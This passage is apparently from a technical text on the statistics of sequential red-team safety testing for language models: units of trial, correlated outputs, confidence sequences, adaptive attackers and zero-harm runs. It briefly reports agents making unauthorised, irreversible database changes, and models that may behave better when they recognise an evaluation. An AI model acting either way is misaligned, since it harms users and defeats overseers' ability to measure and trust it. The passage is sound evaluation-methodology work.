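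A test that allows for prompts whose outputs always agree needs at least the 99 harmless prompts calculated earlier to keep false clearances to 5%, however many outputs it takes from each. With a stake of 1, the test needs 102.

The higher stake suits weakly correlated outputs because a prompt with one harmful output in ten lowers the score by only 7%. It does badly when outputs are identical because a prompt with ten harmful outputs lowers the score by 97%. Splitting the starting money equally between the two stakes avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one. The test then uses an average of at most about 190 prompts for independent outputs and 400 for identical ones.

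### The running average of conditional rates

An evaluator may have no independent clusters, for example when one attacker works through a single long session. The evaluator can then use the tests on individual trials, but their two hypotheses leave out many possible runs. One hypothesis is that the conditional rate never exceeds 1%, and the other is that it never falls below 3%. If the rate is sometimes 0.5% and sometimes 5% during a run, neither hypothesis holds, so neither error limit applies.

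A slightly different score closes most of this gap. Let q be the conditional harm rate at a given trial, whatever it is. The average of 3^X is then 1 + 2q, which is at most e^(2q). Dividing 3^X by e^(2q) therefore gives a factor that averages at most 1 for any q. If S is the number of harmful outputs so far and Q is the sum of the conditional rates so far, then

3^S × e^(−2Q)

is a test supermartingale without any hypothesis about the rates. A similar calculation shows that 3^(−S) × e^(2Q/3) is one too. By Ville's inequality, each has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

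The evaluator doesn't know Q, but can replace it with its value at the rate being tested. If the conditional rates after n trials average at most 1%, then Q is at most 0.01n. If they average at least 3%, Q is at least 0.03n. Both cases lead to the same statistic,

3^S × e^(−0.02n),

with an alarm when it reaches 20 and a clearance when it falls to 1/20. The probability of an alarm at a moment when the running average is 1% or less is at most 5%. So is the probability of a clearance at a moment when it is 3% or more. The indifference region from 1% to 3% is back, but it now refers to the running average of the conditional rates. If the trials happen to be independent, the test takes only about 2% more of them on average than Wald's factors with the same boundaries.

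The same idea gives a *confidence sequence*, a range of plausible values that the evaluator updates after every trial. With a stated probability, the range contains the true value at all times. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes the general method, in which the evaluator keeps a separate score against every candidate value and retains the candidates whose score is still below 1/α.

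To get a range for the running average, the evaluator can replace the 3 in the two scores with another number chosen in advance and allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With e^0.5 as that number, 30 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials give a range from 1.7% to 4.7%, which is valid at every look and under any dependence. An ordinary 95% interval for 1,000 independent trials is narrower, from about 2.0% to 4.3%, but is valid at one look only.

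However, the running average depends on the outputs in a particular run, and shared prompts can make it differ from the harm rate of the source. Suppose the source rate is 3%, a prompt's ten outputs always agree, and the first 15 prompts are harmless. The conditional rate was 3% at each prompt's first output and zero at the nine repeats, which were certain to be harmless once the first was, so the running average is 0.3%. The test clears the model at trial 150, which is correct for the running average but incorrect for the source rate.

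Hsu and Shekhar instead estimate a fixed target, a model's average accuracy on a given list of questions. The evaluator can choose each question based on earlier answers, because the method corrects for each question's probability of selection. Their analysis assumes independent answers, but the guarantee holds even if predictions about which questions are hard are wrong. A drawback of strongly uneven selection is that it lowers the largest permitted stake, by about tenfold if some questions have only a tenth of the average chance of selection. On some data sets, choosing questions uniformly did better than the adaptive rules.

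This correction could also help a red team whose attacker chooses prompts from a fixed list with known probabilities, but not one whose attacker writes new prompts, since there is then no fixed list to average over.

### Attackers that learn

When an attacker learns during the test, the conditional harm rate changes from trial to trial. If the attacker's success rate rises steadily from 1% to 5% over 1,000 trials, the confidence sequence is valid for the running average of 3% without any model of how the attacker learns. But the final rate of 5% is outside the range of 1.7% to 4.7% calculated above, and the attacker may succeed even more often in the next 1,000 trials.

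Attackers' gains from learning vary. *Red-TTT* (2026) reports that an attacking model that updates its own weights during an attack beats a frozen one with the same number of attempts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), however, several adaptive steps worked no better than repeating the first.

An alarm on the running average is useful evidence even if the attacker has improved, because it shows that an attacker of this kind can exceed the acceptable rate. But the test can clear the model too soon. If the attacker fails its first 150 attempts while learning, the test clears the model at trial 150, even though the attacker might succeed every time from trial 400. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker can do with 1,000 attempts should therefore let it use all of them before clearing the model.

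Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a certificate that never expires. In a test of their software, an agent earned a certificate at mission 14 and kept it through 340 consecutive failures. This is consistent with the theory, since the certificate rejects the hypothesis that the success rate never exceeded 80% during the run. It is no evidence that the agent is still reliable.

To make a claim about attackers in general, an evaluator needs sessions from several attackers and counts each attacker's whole session as one cluster, as in Kaur's rule for probes from one expert. The evaluator would need 99 sessions without a harmful output to rule out a rate of 3%, by the same bound used for prompts. Individual probes still give information about the attacker who made them.

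### Averaging and multiplying evidence scores

Red teams often have several scores for the same model, for example from two judges or from two teams that used the same prompts. Multiplying these scores, as one multiplies the factors within a run, is safe when they are independent but can fail badly when they are dependent.

Suppose that when the model is acceptable, each of two scores is 5 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 1, so each is a valid e-value. If the scores always agree, their product is 25 with probability 20%. An evaluator who raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of 20%, above the 5% limit that a valid e-value would guarantee. The average of the two scores is at most 5, so it never triggers the alarm. Polson and colleagues prove that weighted averages of test supermartingales are also test supermartingales, however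 strongly they depend on each other.

Successive runs are an exception. If a second team starts after the first has finished, and its bets would be unfavourable or fair even to someone who knew all of the first team's results, the second run continues the first, and the evaluator may multiply the two scores.

Scores that are averaged together must all be valid with respect to the same history. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) deals with this in experiments on the effects of actions. It divides the time points into interleaved grids and keeps a separate score for each grid. An experimenter who follows a single grid may stop at any look, but the average over all grids is valid only at a time fixed in advance.

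A red team would face this problem if it split a long conversation into ten series, each containing every tenth turn, to reduce serial correlation. Each series might satisfy its condition given its own past. But the turn just before a bet belongs to another series, and a harmful turn may make the next one much more likely to be harmful. The team could average the ten scores at the end of a fixed-length conversation, but could not stop as soon as the average reaches 20.

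## Choosing the unit of trial and restating the indifference region

To get independent evidence, an evaluator has to repeat something from the start, whether a single output, a prompt, a conversation or a whole red-team campaign. Splitting one long conversation into ten series does not produce ten independent conversations. The verdict applies to the unit the evaluator repeats, so the acceptable and unacceptable rates have to refer to that unit too, since 3% of outputs and 3% of campaigns are very different amounts of harm.

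### Four units and the claims they support

| Unit | What the evaluator repeats | What a verdict is about |
|---|---|---|
| Output | the sampling, with a fresh seed | the harm rate of one prompt |
| Prompt | the draw of a prompt from its source | the harm rate over the source |
| Conversation | the whole session, from an empty context | sessions with this kind of user |
| Campaign | the whole attack, with no memory of earlier ones | attacks of this kind and length |

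Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the output as the unit of trial in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They fix one prompt, sample the model repeatedly and compute an exact confidence interval for that prompt's probability of harm. The samples are independent because only the model's randomness varies, but the interval gives no information about other prompts. If no sample is harmful, the interval's lower end is zero.

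To get a better lower bound, Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible outputs and add up the model's probabilities for the harmful branches they find. The sum cannot exceed the prompt's true harm rate. If it is above the acceptable rate, the evaluator can raise an alarm without risking a false one, as long as the judge defines what counts as harmful.

When a claim is about a source of prompts, the prompt is the natural unit of trial, provided the evaluator draws prompts independently. If the prompts come from 50 templates, they count as only 50 trials, one per template.

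When turns in a conversation influence each other, the whole conversation is the natural unit of trial. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports about 4,100 simulated test sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another model reviewed the sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Each session can count as one trial even if its turns are strongly correlated, but sessions that start from the same scenario would still form a cluster.

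Conversations also differ in length, so the harm rate can depend on whether conversations or turns are weighted equally. Suppose 10% of conversations last 20 turns, with a tenth of those turns harmful, and the other 90% last five turns with no harm. The share of harmful turns is 1% if each conversation counts equally, but 3.1% if each turn does, because the harmful turns are all in the longer conversations. In the running example, the model would be acceptable by the first measure and unacceptable by the second.

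### Why a hundred probes may be one trial

In an adaptive campaign, an attacker chooses each probe after seeing the model's response to the last. Suppose one attacker in ten finds an approach that works on 30% of probes and the others never find one. The harm rate per probe is then 3%. If probes were independent, the probability of a hundred failures in a row would be 4.8%. In one of these campaigns it is just over 90%, because nine attackers in ten never succeed. After a few dozen failures, further probes by the same attacker provide almost no information about what a different attacker would achieve.

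Kaur therefore treats the campaign as the trial and defines a repetition as a new start with a different operator or seed and no shared state. Counting each probe as a trial multiplies the apparent sample size by the number of probes in a campaign. A single session can still support a claim about its own running average, as the tests on the conditional harm rate showed.

Campaigns can be very informative trials. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. In a test of whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, it takes about 4,400 harmless outputs to change the odds as much. If the acceptable and unacceptable success rates are 10% and 90% and the error limits are 5%, Wald's test stops once successes and failures differ by two, which takes about 2.4 campaigns on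 average.

The evaluator has to know the campaign's success rate against both acceptable and unsafe models, because even a high rate against unsafe models doesn't keep the test short if the two rates are close. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models and 90% of unsafe ones, the same test would need well over 200 campaigns on average. Kaur recommends measuring the rate for unsafe models on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

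If 18 of 20 campaigns succeed against the reference model, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, the test needs three failed campaigns in a row, rather than two, to clear a model. The estimated rate could also be too high for the model under test if that model recognises evaluations and behaves better during them.

### The indifference region changes with the unit

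Suppose an evaluator samples ten outputs per prompt and counts a prompt as harmful if any of them is. The running example's rates of 1% and 3% refer to outputs, so the evaluator needs the corresponding rates for prompts. They depend on how outputs from the same prompt are related:

| Outputs from one prompt | "Any harm" at a harm rate of 1% | "Any harm" at a harm rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 9.6% | 26.3% |
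| ρ = 0.25, a few prompts always harmful, the rest rarely | 7.5% | 21.0% |
| ρ = 0.25, beta-binomial | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| ρ = 0.25, a few prompts often harmful, the rest never | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| identical | 1% | 3% |

If a prompt's ten outputs are independent, the first column is 1 − 0.99^10 and the second is 1 − 0.97^10. If the outputs are identical, either all ten are harmful or none are, so the rates don't change.

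If the evaluator knows nothing about the correlation, no indifference region for prompts will work. A model with a 1% per-output harm rate can have an any-harm rate as high as 9.6%, while a model with a 3% per-output rate can have one as low as 3%. An observed any-harm rate of 5% could come from a per-output rate of 0.5% or of 5%, and testing more prompts would not show which.

Knowing ρ helps, but only to a limited extent. For ρ = 0.25, the two sources in the table with "a few prompts" give the highest and lowest possible any-harm rates, so the any-harm rate is at most 7.5% for a model at 1% and at least 10.6% for a model at 3%. These two rates can bound the new indifference region, but they are close together. At the lower rate, Wald's test needs an average of about 480 prompts (4,800 outputs), compared with 287 outputs when each comes from a fresh prompt.

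The evaluator can avoid restating the indifference region by giving each prompt a score equal to its share of harmful outputs, as in the tests that bet once per cluster. The average share equals the per-output harm rate however the outputs depend on one another, so the region from 1% to 3% still applies.

An any-harm score is the right choice when the claim is about repeated attempts, for example because an attacker can press "regenerate" ten times. The evaluator should then choose acceptable and unacceptable rates for ten attempts directly, instead of deriving them from the rates for a single attempt.

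### Four prompts out of 328

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can leave the unit unclear. The evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the sampled responses were harmful.

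One of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its five samples, so two or three times. The other three each succeeded between one and five times. The total is therefore between 5 and 18 out of 1,640 responses, an observed rate of 0.3% to 1.1% per response.

The choice of unit would also change the outcome of a test. With prompts as trials and the rates of the running example, the final count of four in 328 favours 1% over 3% by about 9 to 1, less than the 19 to 1 that Wald's test requires. Counting all 1,640 responses as independent trials would treat five responses to the same prompt as five separate pieces of evidence, and the score would be far past the clearance boundary even with 18 harmful responses.

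None of the nine disclosures that Kaur reviewed reported the dependence between trials, and only one result in them came with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Kaur's reporting template would fix this by listing the unit, how many independent trials there were in that unit, how many of them were harmful, the outputs per prompt and ρ. The evaluator already has or can estimate all of these. For a sequential test, a reader also needs p0, p1, the error limits and the stopping rule.

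### How many outputs to draw from each prompt

If fresh prompts are freely available, one response per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows this for a fixed total of T responses. With M responses per prompt, the variance of its estimate is (M × V_between + V_within)/T, where V_between and V_within are the variances between and within prompts. Raising M never reduces this variance.

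*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) supports the same conclusion with measurements on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. It finds that differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance in scores. Its planning method therefore allocates the budget to new questions first, and to other versions of the prompt only when the questions run out.

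Fresh prompts do cost something when experts write them. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt and c_o the cost of one output, including the judge. K prompts with m outputs each cost K(c_p + m × c_o), and the variance of the observed harm rate is proportional to (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/K. Multiplying the two removes K and leaves only two terms that depend on m:

c_o × ρ × m + c_p × (1 − ρ)/m.

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

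m = √((c_p/c_o) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

| Cost of a prompt relative to an output | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 43.6 | 17.3 | 10 |

Suppose a prompt costs $20, an output costs $0.20 and ρ is 0.25. To match the variance of 530 independent trials, the evaluator could use 530 prompts with one output each, for $10,706, or 156 prompts with 17 outputs each, for about $3,650. If a prompt cost only $0.20, the cheapest design would use two outputs per prompt and save just 6% compared with one output per prompt.

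The formula minimises variance, which does not determine a sequential test's error rates. The test that bets once per prompt keeps its error limits for any ρ, and drawing several outputs per prompt also lowers its cost. At ρ = 0.25, it clears a model with a 1% harm rate after about 325 prompts with one output each or about 170 with ten. At the same prices, the first design costs about $6,600 and the second about $3,700, a saving of a little over 40% instead of about two thirds.

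A rough guess at ρ is enough to choose m. In the $20 example, an evaluator who assumed ρ was 0.05 when it was 0.25 would draw 44 outputs per prompt and pay about 12% more for the same variance. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, estimates ρ for damage by AI agents at 0.12 in one group of models and 0.21 in another. If a prompt is ten times as expensive as an output, the best m is about eight for the first group and six for the second.

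The guess matters much more if the error limits depend on it. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, designed a fixed-sample test for household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. The test distinguishes error rates of 5% and 25%, with both error limits at 10%, and they call the range between the two rates the "grey area". Without clustering, 20 households are enough. At ρ = 0.1, the test needs nine households from each of four workers, or 68 from each of two, and no number of households from a single worker is enough.

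When a new worker costs $500 and a household $10, the cheapest of these designs has three workers with 15 households each. When a worker costs $300 and a household $50, two designs tie for cheapest: four workers with nine households each, and five workers with six each. The square-root formula gives 21 and 7 households per worker for these two cases, so it works fairly well even for such small samples. But if the true ρ was higher than the value used in the design, the errors often exceeded their limits, and more so with four workers than with nine.

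Occupational and health researchers face the same choice between more people and more measurements per person. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* generally recommends one measurement from as many people as the budget allows, unless people are expensive to recruit (a high cost ratio) and differ little from each other (a low ρ).

Sampling one output per prompt is a poor way to find the dangerous prompts. Khurdi gave nine models 20 office tasks several times each and compared the database before and after each run to detect unauthorised, irreversible changes. No combination of model and task caused damage every time. Among the 13 harmful combinations in the development data, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one task in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage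 at least once.

These results are consistent with the case for one output per prompt. Running each of many tasks once is an efficient way to measure the average rate of damage, even though it misses most of the tasks that can cause damage. An evaluator who wants to fix or block particular tasks needs to run each one repeatedly.

### When to stop and what to restart

A test that scores each prompt by its share of harmful outputs should stop only after the last output for a prompt. If the first of ten outputs is harmful and the rest are not, the share is 100% after one output and 10% after ten. An evaluator who checks after every output gives each prompt ten chances to show a high share. With independent outputs and a harm rate of 1%, the highest share reached during a prompt averages about 2.9%, almost the unacceptable rate.

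With an any-harm score, the evaluator can move to the next prompt after the first harmful output, because the prompt's score can no longer change. A campaign can likewise stop at its first success, but one stopped after 50 failed probes cannot be counted as a failed campaign of 100 probes.

Each new trial must start with nothing carried over from earlier trials. A conversation starts with an empty context and no stored memory, and the attacker in a campaign starts without notes or successful prompts from earlier campaigns. Khurdi loaded a new copy of the database before every run and checked that only timestamps differed between copies.

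### Runs without harmful outputs

Many safety evaluations find no harm. If the trials are independent, a model with a 1% harm rate has a probability of 0.99^299, or just under 5%, of producing 299 harmless trials in a row. A rule that clears models after 299 harmless trials in a row would therefore wrongly clear this model less than 5% of the time. Keeping the same 5% limit requires 2,995 harmless trials for a harm rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

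Kaur compared these numbers with eight public test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to test for a rate of 0.1%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on them 59% of the time. These figures assume that the prompts are independent.

The next table shows the probability that 300 outputs are all harmless when the true harm rate is 1%. The middle column uses the beta-binomial model.

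| Prompts and outputs per prompt | Independent outputs | ρ = 0.25 | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 150 × 2 | 4.9% | 7.2% | 22% |
| 60 × 5 | 4.9% | 13.9% | 55% |
| 30 × 10 | 4.9% | 23.5% | 74% |

If all outputs for the same prompt are identical, an evaluator who uses 30 prompts has effectively run only 30 trials, and a model with a 1% harm rate passes three times out of four. Even at an intermediate correlation of ρ = 0.25, the error rate is almost five times the intended one.

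A rule that clears a model only after 299 harmless trials also has an indifference region, though evaluators seldom state it. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a harm rate of about 0.017% or lower. The region runs from there to 1%, a factor of 58, compared with a factor of three in the running example. The rule is suitable when any confirmed harm should block a release, but it will reject many models whose rates are well below 1%. A model with a rate of 0.5%, for example, would fail 78% of the time.

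Distinguishing two nearby rates takes more harmless trials than ruling out a single rate. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 harmless independent trials to shift the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% by a factor of ten.

### Fixed lists of prompts

Many benchmarks are fixed lists, and an evaluator can test the harm rate on the list itself by running its prompts in random order without repeats. If D of the N prompts are harmful and the evaluator has found S of them in the first t, the next prompt is harmful with probability (D − S)/(N − t). As in the earlier library of 200 prompts, this negative dependence means that the test needs fewer harmless trials than with an unlimited source:

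| Prompts on the list, 1% of them harmful | Harmless prompts needed to limit false clearance to 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 500 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| unlimited | 299 |

The random order also removes the problem of similar prompts. Suppose a list of 1,000 prompts contains 50 families of 20 paraphrases, and the prompts in a family always give the same result. Any prompt is still equally likely to come next, so the formula holds. But the guarantee covers only these 1,000 prompts. For a claim about the source the families were drawn from, the evaluator has 50 trials, one per family.

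A fixed list of prompts doesn't need an indifference region if the evaluator is willing to run most of it. With 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 2%, an alarm is certain to be correct at the twentieth harmful prompt, and a clearance is certain to be correct once the harmful prompts found plus the prompts not yet run total fewer than 20.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, combine such certain verdicts with a sequential test to decide whether any of several edited versions of a program is better than the current one on a fixed set of tasks. In six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own system prompt, their system made every decision correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. They also prove that drawing a task a second time adds no information about a fixed table of scores.

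The guarantee applies to the scores that the programs actually received. If each of 1,000 prompts elicits a harmful output 1% of the time, one pass through the list might produce seven harmful outputs and another thirteen. A claim about the model's expected rate on the list has to allow for this variation. It also requires that a score doesn't depend on when the evaluator obtains it. Wang and colleagues note that this condition can fail if the other requests in a batch affect the output.

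When an evaluator estimates the expected rate on a list, repeated outputs per item become more useful as the sample covers more of the list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance from choosing M of N items as (1 − M/N)S²/M, where S² is the variance between items. This term is zero when the sample includes every item. The remaining variance comes from the randomness of the outputs, and more outputs per item can reduce it.

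Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and use the disagreement between runs of the same task to narrow the confidence interval. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction was 30.6%. The budget has to be fixed in advance, so these intervals don't by themselves allow the evaluator to stop at any time.

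Recent sequential methods differ in whether they test a list or a wider population. The method in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) identifies the best few of several models and can skip models whose position is already clear. The next table compares its sampling assumptions with those of three other methods.

| Method | How the items arrive | What may depend on what | What the guarantee covers |
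|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo | a fixed list in random order, or independent draws | models' scores on the same item | the list, or the population |
| Wang and colleagues | a fixed list in random order | scores in the table, in any way | the scores obtained |
| Kuang and Xia | independent draws | models' scores on the same question | the population |
| Hsu and Shekhar | a fixed list, with questions chosen adaptively | nothing: answers are independent across questions | expected accuracy on the list |

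The first and third methods allow any dependence between models, which is essential for rankings because a hard item is usually hard for every model. But when the items are meant to represent a population, both methods require them to be drawn independently, so a benchmark built from templates would violate this assumption unless each template counted as one item.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach that ends the evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, instead of testing a threshold. It warns that the stopping decision may be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or the model changes during the evaluation. A red team that lets its attacker learn chooses items adaptively by design, so it should use such a rule only between whole campaigns.
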